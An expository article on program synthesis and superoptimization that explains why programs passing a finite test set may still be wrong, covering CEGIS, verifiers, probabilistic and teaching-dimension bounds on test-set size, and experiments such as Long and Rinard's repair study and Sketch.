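# Incorrect programs that pass their tests in program synthesis and superoptimization

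## How programs are searched for and checked against tests

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. The description may be a logical formula, a few worked examples, or an older program whose behaviour the new one must match. People use synthesizers to reformat spreadsheet columns, complete half-written code and repair bugs. A superoptimizer is a related tool that starts from working code and looks for the fastest or shortest code that does the same thing.

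Many program synthesizers and superoptimizers generate large numbers of programs, run each one on a few inputs, and discard any that give a wrong output. A program that passes is correct on those inputs but may be wrong on others, so a system that does no further checking may give its user an incorrect program. The questions are how often this happens, what prevents it, and whether it happens more often when the search covers more programs.

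### Synthesis as search

Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, writes the whole problem as one formula:

∃P. ∀x. φ(x, P(x))

In words, the task is to find a program P such that, for every input x, x and the output P(x) together satisfy the condition φ. This condition is the *specification*, the full statement of what the program must do on every input. It is hard to check by testing because it covers every input. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion runs a second would take more than 500 years.

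Early researchers derived programs from proofs rather than by trial and error. In deductive synthesis, a theorem prover proves that a suitable output exists for every input, and the program is extracted from the proof, which makes it correct by construction. This requires a complete formal specification, and Gulwani, Polozov and Singh point out in *Program Synthesis* (2017) that the specification was often as complicated as the program itself. Much of the field moved to search instead. Solar-Lezama writes in *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018) that search is what separates a synthesizer from an ordinary compiler, which applies its translation rules in a preset order.

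A search needs a *program space*, the set of all programs that it may propose. Designers often describe this space with a grammar. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh, Fisman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of finding the larger of two integers x and y. The space contains no correct program if the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, but it does contain one if the grammar also allows "if … then … else". Richer grammars are harder to search because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani and colleagues estimate that the best superoptimizer of 2017 could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, and that the space containing an expert's version of MD5, a standard hash function, has 10⁵⁹⁴³ programs.

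The search also needs a way to propose *candidates*, programs it has not yet accepted or rejected. Torlak's course slides, *Program Synthesis*, compare several ways of doing this on one toy task, computing 4x with bit shifts. The shift x << n moves the binary digits of x left by n places, which multiplies x by 2ⁿ.

- An enumerative search builds every expression from the smallest upwards. If the only test input is 0, it stops at once with the constant 0, which is indeed four times zero. With a second test input, 1, it has to go on until it reaches x << 2.
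- A solver-based search starts from a template with a gap, x << ?, and turns the tests into equations. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 these are 0 << n = 0, 1 << n = 4 and 2 << n = 8, and a logic solver returns n = 2.
- A stochastic search changes the current candidate at random and tends to keep the changes that improve its outputs on the tests.

Genetic programming is a variant of random search that maintains a population of programs and recombines pieces of them. More recently, language models have begun to write candidate programs from descriptions in plain English. All these methods can produce a candidate with no guarantee that it is correct, so it must be checked.

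### Where the verdict comes from

The weakest check on a program is a list of examples from a user. In Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature, for instance, the user types the desired result for a row or two and the system fills in the rest. The specification exists only as the user's intent, so the system has only a *test set*, a finite list of inputs with their expected outputs, and gets more information only if the user supplies it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) treats the presence of an explicit formal specification as a key difference between formal inductive synthesis and traditional machine learning. By that standard, programming by example belongs with machine learning.

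With a reference program, tests take almost no effort to make, because anyone can run it on any input to get the correct output. Superoptimizers have such a reference in the code being optimized. The test inputs still have to be chosen well. Alur and colleagues discuss the average of two unsigned 32-bit numbers. The obvious expression, (x + y)/2, is wrong because the sum can overflow 32 bits before the division. A reference program that first widens the numbers to 64 bits gives the correct answer. Tests with small numbers will never reveal a difference between the two, but about half of the pairs drawn uniformly from the full range will cause an overflow.

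A logical specification makes it possible to prove a program correct. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, the specification requires that the output be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. A *verifier* tries to prove a candidate correct on all inputs, usually with a logic solver. When the proof fails, the verifier can often return a *counterexample*, an input on which the candidate violates the specification. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the search proposes x + y, which is correct on the test inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The verifier then finds the counterexample (1, 1), where the sum is 2 but the larger number is 1. Many synthesizers add the counterexample to the test set and search again, a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

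A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an incorrect program, given its model of the machine or language. A proof about a simplified machine may not hold on the real one. Many tools use only a *bounded check*, which covers all inputs or loop iterations up to a fixed limit. According to Torlak's slides, even a test suite or an end user can serve as the verifier in CEGIS. The loop still runs, but the only evidence that its final program is correct is then that it passed the tests or that the user found no error.

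*Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) lists the queries that a synthesizer can make to an outside source of truth, which gives a way to compare users, reference programs and logical specifications. An input-output query returns the correct output for one input. A user can answer this occasionally, while a reference program can answer it as often as needed. A correctness query returns whether the candidate as a whole is correct, and a stronger version also returns a counterexample if it is not. A solver can answer correctness queries using a logical specification, or a reference program that someone has translated into logic. A user with a spreadsheet can answer them only by reading the synthesized program or checking every row.

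### Two examples that do not settle a function

Suppose a user's only example is that the input 2 should produce 4. The programs x + 2, 2x, x² and the constant 4 all fit. If the user adds a second example, that 3 should produce 9, only x² still fits out of these four, but 5x − 6 also fits both examples.

| Program | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2x | 4 | 6 | 8 |
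| constant 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x² | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 5x − 6 | 4 | 9 | 14 |

There are infinitely many such programs. Adding k(x − 2)(x − 3) to x² gives a program that passes both tests for any number k, because the added term is zero at 2 and at 3. With k = −1, the result is 5x − 6. A third example at x = 4 rules out all of these except x², but adding k(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to x² gives programs of degree three that pass all three tests. The number of examples needed to rule out every incorrect program therefore depends on which programs the search could propose. If the program space contains polynomials of every degree, no finite number of examples is enough. If it contains only polynomials up to degree two, three examples at different inputs are always enough. If it contains only the first four programs in the table, the two original examples are enough.

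A *spurious program* is one that passes every test in the test set but violates the specification. The program 5x − 6 is spurious if the user wants squares, but if the user wants five times the input less six, x² is spurious instead. Neither the code nor the examples are enough to determine which case applies. If there is a reference program, running it at x = 4 would settle the question. If there is a logical specification, a verifier would search for an input where x² and 5x − 6 differ. Their difference factors as (x − 2)(x − 3), so every number except 2 and 3, the two inputs in the test set, is a counterexample.

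*False acceptance* occurs when a system returns a spurious program as its answer. It depends on the order in which the search tries candidates as well as on how many spurious programs there are, so a program space can be full of spurious programs without any false acceptance occurring. For example, if the user wants squares, a search that tries x² before 5x − 6 and stops at the first program that passes returns the right answer.

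### Why systems test before they prove

If a sound verifier is available, one could in principle send it every candidate and skip the tests. Speed rules this out. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, reports about 40 programs a second with an exact logical comparison and 50,000 with a few hand-picked test inputs, and Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, measured well under 100 proofs a second for their superoptimizer STOKE against just under 500,000 test runs. (A candidate may need several test runs, so the second gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

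Tests are also efficient because a random string of machine instructions almost never computes the desired function, and one or two well-chosen inputs are usually enough to show that it doesn't. Only the few candidates that pass need the slower proof of correctness.

In *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, Bansal and Aiken (2006) use a cascade of this sort to find short replacements for sequences of x86 machine instructions. Their system runs each candidate on two random machine states and compares a hash of the results with a table of the sequences to be improved. If it finds a match, it runs both sequences on 18 test states. It calls a logic solver for an exact comparison only if they agree on all 18. The first step handles about 500,000 candidates a second on one processor. At that rate, the 3.11 billion candidates of length three take less than two hours, whereas checking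 them all with a solver at 100 proofs a second would take almost a year.

The drawback is that the correctness of the result now depends on the last stage. Weak tests only waste time if a sound verifier runs at the end, because it rejects any incorrect program that passes them, but without a verifier only the tests can catch errors.

### How broad is a search?

*Search breadth* means the number of distinct candidates that a system compares with the test set. A designer can raise it by enlarging the program space or letting the search run longer. Search breadth can be much smaller than the number of programs in the space. Bansal and Aiken count 162.1 billion x86 sequences of length three. Most differ only in the names of registers and constants, or use an instruction that a more efficient one could replace. After their system removes these, 3.11 billion remain, about one in fifty. Enumerative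 synthesizers can cut further by keeping only one of any set of expressions that agree on all the current test inputs. A solver-based search may never run most candidates individually, because its equations rule them out in bulk. A figure like 10⁷⁹ is therefore the number of programs a search could in principle return, rather than the number it ran.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studies automatic program repair, where each candidate is a patch to a faulty program. Long and Rinard took 69 real defects from eight open-source applications and built 16 search spaces for each defect by allowing patches at more places in the code and adding new kinds of edit. They analyzed the full spaces separately from the parts that two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, could explore in 12 hours.

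For 45 of the defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For the rest, the explored parts of the spaces typically contained hundreds of times as many passing patches as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times as many. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to its test suite, which has ten times as many tests as any other in the study.

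Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer. Long and Rinard explain that more candidates take longer to test, so the 12 hours may run out. They also note that incorrect patches that pass the tests may come up first and block the correct one. Only this second problem is false acceptance, so the drop in correct repairs may partly reflect the time limit.

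Evidence on false acceptance comes in several forms, which do not all measure the same thing. A mathematical result can limit the chance that any wrong program in a search space passes the tests, but only under its assumptions, typically about how the test inputs are drawn. A controlled experiment that varies the breadth of the search and holds the tests fixed is the most direct way to see whether breadth causes false acceptance. Logs of verifier rejections record wrong programs that passed the tests but failed verification. Bansal and Aiken, for example, found instruction pairs that agreed on all 18 test states but failed the exact comparison. These are near misses rather than false acceptances, and the logs cannot include errors that the verifier also failed to detect. *Held-out tests*, which researchers keep from the search and run afterwards on the accepted programs, give an actual failure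 rate. That rate is probably too low, since a wrong program can pass the held-out tests too. Reports of single failures show that false acceptance can happen, and sometimes explain how, but they cannot show how often it happens.

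## Mathematical results on how many wrong programs survive a test set

A function from three bits to one bit has eight possible inputs and can output 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose the program space contains one program for each function, so that exactly one is correct. Each test on a new input eliminates the half of the remaining programs that output the wrong bit. After four tests on different inputs, 16 programs remain, of which 15 are incorrect. Even after seven tests, one incorrect program remains along with the correct one.

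On each of the four untested inputs, eight of the 16 survivors output 0 and the other eight output 1. Passing the tests therefore gives no information about the output on any other input. The "no free lunch" theorems for synthesis generalize this result.

Using a smaller program space can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to rule out every wrong program, or not reduce it at all. Suppose the space has eight programs, each of which looks at a different subset of three input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. Tests on 100, 010 and 001 show which bits a program looks at, so three tests leave only the correct one. Suppose instead that the space has nine programs, one that always outputs 1 and eight that each output 0 on a different single input and 1 on the rest. If "always 1" is correct, each test removes only one wrong program, so all eight inputs are needed, as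 many as for the full space of 256 functions on three bits.

The difference arises because each wrong program in the space of eight fails on half of the inputs, while each wrong program in the space of nine fails on only one input.

### Random tests

A program's error rate, ε, is the fraction of inputs on which it gives a wrong output. If the test inputs are independent random draws, the program passes one test with probability 1 − ε and all m tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Out of N programs with this error rate, an average of N(1 − ε)ᵐ survive. This average holds even if many of the programs share the same mistakes.

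The table uses m = 32, the number of tests in STOKE's test sets, and a trillion wrong programs.

| Error rate | Chance of passing 32 tests | Average survivors out of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 233 |
| 0.01 | 0.725 | 725 billion |
| 1 in 2³² | 0.999999993 | all but about 7,450 |

Programs with an error rate of 1 in 2³² are easy to write by accident. For example, a program might check whether a signed 32-bit number x is positive by computing −x and reading its top bit, which is 1 for negative numbers. This works for every x except the most negative number, −2³¹, which has no positive counterpart in 32 bits. Negating it gives −2³¹ again, so the program wrongly classifies it as positive. Random testing would need about three billion draws to have an even chance of hitting that input, but an engineer who knows to try extreme values would find it at once.

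Real program spaces contain a mixture of error rates, and testing changes the mixture. Suppose a space contains a trillion programs with an error rate of 0.5 and a thousand with an error rate of 0.01. After 32 random tests, an average of 233 programs from the large group and 725 from the small one remain. After 100 tests, almost certainly none of the large group remain, but an average of 366 from the small group do. After a few dozen tests, the number of wrong programs that survive therefore depends mostly on how many programs in the space are nearly right, rather than on how many are hopeless.

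### How many tests are enough

The survivor formula can be turned around to give the number of tests needed. The chance that at least one wrong program survives is no greater than the average number of survivors, N(1 − ε)ᵐ. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most N·e^(−εm). Requiring that to be no more than some small probability δ, and taking logarithms, gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

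With that many random tests, the probability that even one program with an error rate of ε or more passes them all is at most δ. This bound covers every program in the space at once, so it holds regardless of the order in which the search tries programs or how it chooses among those that pass.

For N = 10¹² and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives (27.63 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 3,224 tests. Making the space a thousand times larger adds only 6.91 to ln N, so about 691 more tests are enough. A space of 10⁷⁹ programs, which Gulwani and colleagues say the best superoptimizer of 2017 could handle, would require about 18,700 tests. The space around MD5, with 10⁵⁹⁴³ programs, would require about 1.4 million.

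This is encouraging for broad searches if the number of tests can grow with the search space. It is much less reassuring with a fixed test set, because the average number of survivors at any given error rate is proportional to N. For a trillion programs and 32 tests, the survivor formula shows only that, with 99% probability, no survivor is wrong on more than about 64% of inputs.

The bound is useless against very rare errors. With ε set to 1 in 2³² and a trillion programs, it requires about 138 billion random tests. That is 32 times the number of 32-bit inputs, so trying every input once would take less work.

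It also measures errors on the distribution that produced the tests. If people use the program on different inputs, its error rate there may be anything. Tests on small numbers never expose the overflow in (x + y)/2, as the previous section described. Uniformly random tests rarely include equal arguments, which may be common in practice, because two random 32-bit numbers are equal only about once in four billion draws. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, offered a theory of how many test points are needed to conclude that a program is correct with a given probability, as an alternative to predicting its behaviour from a "supposed" distribution of inputs in use.

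N must count every program that the search could have returned under any test results, and that set must be fixed before anyone draws the tests. For example, a "synthesizer" might copy the test set into a lookup table and return 0 for every other input. It proposes a single candidate, which always passes. With N = 1, the formula would give 461 tests as enough for an error rate below 1%, yet the table may be wrong on nearly every untested input. The right N is the number of tables it could have written. Similarly, a random search guided by test scores may visit only a million candidates, but N is larger because different scores would have led it to other candidates. A designer who adds operations to the language after seeing which tests fail also enlarges N, usually without counting the added programs. The bound does not apply to a test set built from CEGIS counterexamples, because they are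 not random draws.

### Short programs and lookup tables

One way to limit N is to limit program length. There are at most 2ᵇ programs of b bits, so ln N is at most 0.69b, and the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the length.

Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, built a general theorem on this idea. They used Valiant's definition of learning, which requires an algorithm to take random examples and return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with an error rate of at most ε. Both the number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially. They proved that any polynomial-time method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the examples meets this definition.

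"Nearly" allows the rule to get longer as the number of examples m increases, provided its length grows more slowly than m, for instance like √m. The required number of tests then also grows like √m, so m eventually overtakes it. A lookup table fails this condition because each new example lengthens it by a fixed amount, so m never overtakes the required number of tests.

A variant of the bound limits each surviving program's error rate according to the program's length. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, then after m random tests, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving program of b bits has an error rate of at most (0.69b + ln(1/δ))/m. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.01, that limit is 3.9% for a program of 50 bits and 35% for one of 500 bits. This is a reason to prefer the shorter of two programs that pass, though the bound doesn't guarantee that either is correct.

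The arithmetic behind these results uses only the fact that there are few short programs. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a page in an online notebook, disputes that such results prove simple programs are more likely to be true. A list of 2⁵⁰ very long programs, fixed before the tests, would get the same guarantee as all the programs of 50 bits. So a length limit helps a synthesizer only if a sufficiently good program happens to be short.

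### Picking the fastest survivor

A superoptimizer selects the fastest program that passes the tests. In the earlier example of three-bit functions, 16 candidates pass all four tests, and only one is correct. If speed is unrelated to correctness, each candidate is equally likely to be the fastest, so the superoptimizer selects the correct one with probability 1/16.

By the same reasoning, a broader search against a fixed test set is more likely to return a wrong program. Suppose there is one correct program, every wrong program has an error rate of 0.5, and the wrong programs pass or fail independently of each other. With a billion wrong programs and 32 tests, an average of 0.23 wrong programs pass, and the passing program that scores best on the search objective is correct about 89% of the time. With a trillion wrong programs it is correct about once in 233 times, and with a quadrillion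 about once in 233,000. Ten more tests offset each thousandfold increase in wrong programs, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

If cost and correctness are unrelated, continuing to search for a faster program after the first success doesn't lower the chance of ending with a correct one. In the three-bit example, a search that tries programs in random order and stops at the first survivor also has a 1/16 chance of being right. The assumption is doubtful for speed, because skipping a case often saves time. The shortcut for "is x positive?" takes two operations, a negation and a shift that moves the top bit into place. One correct version takes four, because before the shift it also computes the complement of x and takes its bitwise AND with −x, which keeps the top bit 0 for −2³¹. If no test contains −2³¹, both versions pass, and a superoptimizer that minimizes instruction count ranks the wrong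 one higher.

Even a mild tendency for wrong programs to run faster lowers the odds that the fastest survivor is correct. Suppose the running times of the 16 survivors are exponentially distributed, and the wrong programs take half as long on average as the correct one. The chance that the correct one is fastest then falls from 1/16 to 1/31. A longer search lowers the odds further, since it has more chances to find a program that is fast because it leaves something out.

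Choosing by length can have the opposite effect. A table of memorized answers may run quickly, but it is long, so a preference for short code tends to exclude it. The odds of 1/16 are therefore a neutral starting point, and the actual odds depend on the characteristics of the wrong programs in a given space.

### Tests chosen by someone who knows the answer

Random draws are a wasteful way to choose tests if one already knows the correct program. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. The teacher knows the target, a function with yes-or-no outputs, and the class C of functions that the learner might consider. The learner may return any function in C that fits the examples. A *teaching sequence* is a list of examples that only the target fits, and the *teaching dimension* of the class is the length of the shortest teaching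 sequence for the target that is hardest to teach:

td(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

In the language of synthesis, this is the smallest test set that leaves no spurious program, for the least favourable specification in the class.

The teaching dimension can be as large as the number of functions minus one, because in the worst case each example rules out only one other function. Goldman and Kearns prove this with the same construction as the nine-program space above, which has one function that always answers yes and, for each input, another that answers no only on that input. To teach the "always yes" function with 32-bit inputs, the teacher would have to show all 2³² inputs. If that function is removed, a single example is enough to teach any of the others, because each has an input on which it alone answers no.

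Other classes need very few tests for their size. One example is the class of rules that require some of n bits to have particular values and ignore the rest. With five bits there are 243 such rules. Suppose the target requires the first bit to be 0 and the second and fifth to be 1. Goldman and Kearns's method would start with two inputs that satisfy the rule, 01001 and 01111. These differ in the third and fourth bits, which proves that those bits are irrelevant. Three more inputs, 11001, 00001 and 01000, each change one of the other bits and do not satisfy the rule, so all three of those bits must be relevant. These five tests exclude the other 242 rules. In general, r + 2 tests are enough for a rule with r relevant bits, or n + 1 if every bit is relevant. With 20 bits there are about 3.5 billion rules, and no target needs more than 21 tests.

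Rectangles on a grid are similar. In d dimensions, 2 + 2d well-placed points identify any box, however fine the grid is. Two are opposite corners of the box, and the rest lie just outside its faces, one per face. For a rectangle in the plane, that makes six points.

Goldman and Kearns also explain the contrast between the eight odd-or-even programs and the nine single-exception ones. They call a class of functions closed under exclusive-or if, for any two functions in it, the function that answers yes exactly where they differ is also in the class. In such a class, each well-chosen test removes at least half of the remaining rivals, so a logarithmic number of tests is enough. Their formula gives three tests for the eight odd-or-even programs and eight for the full set of 256, which is also closed. The nine-program class is not closed, and its tests do not always remove half of the remaining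 rivals.

A synthesizer usually cannot use these minimal test sets, because constructing one requires the correct program. Even with that program, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. This is the set cover problem, since each test exposes some of the wrong programs and the goal is to expose them all with as few tests as possible. A greedy method, which always takes the test that exposes the most remaining programs, finds a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

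A synthesizer that must identify the target program exactly, and can only ask for the correct output on inputs it chooses, needs at least td(C) questions in the worst case, where td(C) is the teaching dimension of the program space C. This is because its questions and their answers form a teaching sequence. A user who answers by hand may therefore have to answer at least that many questions, however well they are chosen. If, for every input, the space contains a program that differs from the target only on that input, the synthesizer must ask about every input.

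### What a single branch does

Romanik and Vitter (1996), in *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments*, asked the same question about small programs that take a rational number and return one. They defined the *testing complexity* of a class of programs as the smallest k such that every program in the class has a set of k inputs that separates it from all programs in the class that compute something else. A class of n programs has a testing complexity of at most n − 1. Polynomials of degree up to d need d + 1 points, which generalizes the argument about x² and 5x − 6 in the previous section.

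Allowing a single "if … then … else" can make every finite test set insufficient. One example is the class of programs that compare two values and then do one arithmetic operation in each branch, where each value is either x or a constant. Romanik and Vitter consider a program in this class whose condition, 0 < 3, is always true, so it computes x + 2. For any finite test set whose largest input is M, the program "if x ≤ M then x + 2 else x − 2" belongs to the same class and passes every test, but is wrong on every number larger than M.

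Exact correctness is out of reach, so the question becomes when random tests make a program *approximately* correct, meaning that its output differs little from the right one on average. The formula with ln N does not help here because the constants can be any rational number, which makes N infinite. The analysis instead uses a measure of how flexible the class is, the *VCP-dimension*, which adapts the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension from learning theory. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs positive or not positive, some program in the class produces exactly that pattern. The VCP-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For yes-or-no functions, the class of all 256 three-bit functions has dimension 8, and the class of the nine single-exception functions has dimension 1.

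A closely related quantity, the pseudo-dimension d, allows each output to be shifted by a constant first. Romanik and Vitter prove that if d is finite, a finite number of random tests is enough to ensure, with high probability, that every surviving program is approximately correct. The branching program that defeats every exact test set is therefore harmless in this weaker sense. With many random tests, inputs above M are rare, so errors there add little to the average, provided there is a cap on how much a single wrong output can count.

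For quadratic polynomials (d = 3) with single errors capped at 1, their theorem requires about 800,000 random tests to guarantee an average error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, although three chosen points determine a quadratic exactly. The theorem must hold for every class of the same dimension and every distribution of inputs, so it is better suited to comparing classes than to deciding when to stop testing.

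For straight-line code, which has no branches or loops, n lines of addition, subtraction and multiplication have a VCP-dimension of at least n + 1 and at most of order n² log n. Putting an "if" around two such blocks roughly doubles the dimension. By this measure, for long enough programs, a sequence of "if" statements is harder to test than the same number nested inside each other, although nested code is often harder for people to read.

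Allowing exponentiation and rounding down has a much bigger effect, and eight-line programs then have infinite dimension. A constant between 0 and 1 can encode any sequence of binary digits, and eight lines are enough to read out the digit at position x. The constant can therefore store the answers to any finite test set. Limiting the number of instructions does not prevent a search from returning such a program unless the search also limits the number of digits in constants.

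Romanik and Vitter also ran an experiment suggesting that typical programs are far less varied than the worst case. They generated about a million random ten-line programs and recorded on which of 16 random inputs each gave a positive output. There are 65,536 possible patterns, but the programs produced only 1,574 on average. A broad search may therefore compare far fewer behaviours than programs. It is less clear how far this applies to realistic software. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attempts to apply learning theory to testing as hard to use on software in general, because they depend on an algorithm that can provably learn the behaviour of arbitrary systems.

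### Finding a perfect test set is as hard as verification

For programs with loops and unlimited memory, there may be no procedure for finding a finite test set that excludes every rival, even if one exists. Budd and Angluin proved the central result in 1982. They distinguished two notions of a good test set, which *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) restates as follows. A test set is *reliable* for a program P if P's agreement with the correct program on those tests implies that they agree on every input. It is *adequate* relative to a set of alternative programs if it distinguishes P from every alternative that computes something different. Defining adequacy requires a set of alternatives but no specification. If one of the alternatives is correct, an adequate test set is also reliable.

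*Using Constraints to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (Offutt and Pan, 1994) summarizes the theorem that a computable procedure for generating adequate test data exists if and only if one exists for deciding whether two programs are equivalent, and that in general neither exists.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives one half of the proof in a few lines. Suppose a tool could produce an adequate test set for P. One could then decide whether an alternative program Q is equivalent to P by running both on that test set. If their results differ on any test, the programs are not equivalent. Otherwise, they are equivalent, because the test set is adequate. The tool would therefore solve the equivalence problem, which is undecidable for general-purpose languages.

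Bergadano and Gunetti's method starts with no tests and a finite set of alternatives to a program P. It finds an alternative that fits the tests so far, looks for an input on which that alternative and P differ, adds the input to the tests, and repeats. If the two are equivalent, it discards the alternative. When no remaining alternative fits the tests, the test set is adequate. This requires deciding equivalence at each step. Their implementation instead searches possible inputs for a limited time, so it may discard an alternative that differs from P only on an input the search never reached.

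The loop closely resembles CEGIS, and the theorem explains why CEGIS needs a verifier. In general, a procedure that could generate tests that no wrong program passes would also be a verifier. The theorem does not rule out perfect test sets for restricted languages. For example, code without loops on 32-bit numbers has finitely many inputs, so equivalence is decidable and adequate tests can be constructed, though the computation may be enormous.

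### Programs that cannot be almost right

In some restricted languages, a single test can rule out every wrong program, however large the space of programs is. Budd and colleagues study programs in LISP, a language built around nested lists, that use only three operations: take the first part of a list, take the rest, and join two pieces. The programs also may not take a structure apart only to put it back together unchanged. Such a program can rearrange its input but cannot inspect it. If every item in the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. For example, if (a b c) becomes (c a), the program returned the third item followed by the first. Budd and colleagues prove that if two such programs agree on one input with distinct items, they agree on every input. The input (a a a) would not be enough, because many rearrangements of it look the same.

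Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree on at most d inputs, because their difference has at most d roots. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If a polynomial of total degree d is not identically zero, and each variable gets a value drawn at random from a finite set S of numbers, the polynomial evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of S.

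In the two-variable case, let xᵏ be the highest power of x that appears in the polynomial. Its coefficient is a polynomial in y of degree at most d − k, so the random value of y makes that coefficient zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. Otherwise, substituting y leaves a polynomial in x of degree k, which has at most k roots, so the random value of x is a root with probability at most k/|S|. The probability that the original polynomial evaluates to zero is therefore at most the sum of these bounds, d/|S|. The proof for more variables repeats the same step.

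Suppose that the specification and every candidate are polynomials of degree at most 10, and that the tests draw each variable from 1,000 values. A wrong candidate passes a random test with probability at most 1%, so its error rate on those values is at least 99%. With a trillion candidates, seven random tests are enough for 99% confidence that no wrong program survives. The earlier calculation needed 3,224 tests for the same number of candidates and the same confidence, and still allowed surviving programs to have an error rate of almost 1%. Fewer tests are enough here because this space contains no nearly correct programs.

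Without the assumption that the candidate is a polynomial, random tests can show only that it is right on most inputs. Romanik and Vitter describe how to use such a program to get an answer that is probably right for any given input. For example, if a program p is meant to compute f(x) = x and is right on most inputs, f(x) can be computed as p(x + y) − p(y) for a random y. Both calls are on random-looking inputs, so each is probably right, and if both are, the answer is right even if p fails on x itself. This corrects the output at run time without finding the error in p.

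The lemma can also fail for computer arithmetic, because machine integers wrap around at 2³² and the argument about roots doesn't hold in that number system. The expression 2³¹·x has degree 1, so it should be zero for only one value of x, but with wraparound it is zero for every even x. The programs x and x + 2³¹·x therefore agree on half of all inputs. Programs with branches can agree on even more. For example, "if x = 12345 then 0 else x²" agrees with x² on every number except 12345.

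## Experiments that enlarge the program space under counterexample-guided synthesis

With a fixed test set, the average number of wrong programs that pass grows in proportion to the number of programs in the space. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) adds each counterexample from the verifier to the test set. A larger program space may then lead to more rounds of synthesis and verification, which researchers can count, rather than more wrong answers.

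### The loop on a small case

Suppose a programmer wants a function that caps an integer at 100, for inputs from 0 to 255. The specification is a reference program that returns the smaller of x and 100. The program space is a template with two gaps, "if x > a then b else x", where a and b can each be any integer from 0 to 255. Only two of these 65,536 programs are correct, the ones where b is 100 and a is either 99 or 100.

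In each round, the search considers the candidates that pass every test so far and picks the one with the smallest a, breaking ties by the smallest b. The verifier compares this candidate with the reference program. It either proves the candidate correct, which ends the loop, or returns a counterexample, which is added to the test set with its correct output.

| Round | Test set | Candidate | Counterexample |
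|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7→7 | if x > 0 then 7 else x | 200 (gives 7, should be 100) |
| 2 | 7→7, 200→100 | if x > 7 then 100 else x | 50 (gives 100, should be 50) |
| 3 | 7→7, 200→100, 50→50 | if x > 50 then 100 else x | 99 (gives 100, should be 99) |
| 4 | 7→7, 200→100, 50→50, 99→99 | if x > 99 then 100 else x | none |

The first test leaves 63,751 programs, and the three counterexamples reduce these to 193, then 150, then 101. Of the 101 programs that still pass all four tests when the loop stops, 99 are spurious. One is "if x > 150 then 100 else x", which returns 120 for the input 120. The verifier proved the final answer correct, which the tests alone could not have done.

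The first candidate in the table passes its only test but is wrong on every input except 0 and 7. A sound verifier rejects it, which adds one round, but a system without a verifier would have returned it as the answer.

There can be many extra rounds. Each counterexample is a new input and rules out at least the candidate that failed on it, so there cannot be more counterexamples than there are inputs or programs. Both numbers are enormous for realistic problems, so CEGIS is practical only if it needs far fewer rounds than these limits allow.

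### Sketch

Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed CEGIS for Sketch, a system that fills gaps in partly written programs. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) gives the example of isolating the lowest 0 in a 32-bit word. A programmer may remember that the trick uses two additions, a complement and a bitwise AND, but not remember the constants. Given the expression ~(x + ??) & (x + ??) and a slow reference program that checks the bits one by one, Sketch fills the gaps with 0 and 1 in less than a second. It searches for both candidates and counterexamples with SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

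Solar-Lezama's *bounded observation hypothesis* is that most sketches have a small set of inputs such that any way of filling the gaps that works on those inputs works on every input. His example is removing an item from a doubly linked list. Apart from the ordinary case of an item in the middle, code usually goes wrong only in a few situations, such as when the item is the first, the last or the only one.

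He tested the hypothesis on 30 benchmarks by plotting the number of rounds against the logarithm of the number of distinct programs in each space. The fitted line rises by one round for every 40,000-fold increase in the number of programs, and it accounts for about two thirds of the variation. One would expect this if each counterexample removes a large fraction of the remaining programs.

The hypothesis fails for some sketches. One benchmark adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries are all unknown. Each input constrains only one entry, so Sketch needs roughly one round for each of the 256 possible inputs. Another sketch requires an integer whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No such integer exists, but for any finite number of digits, some integer fits the pattern, so the loop would never end without a limit on the integer's size.

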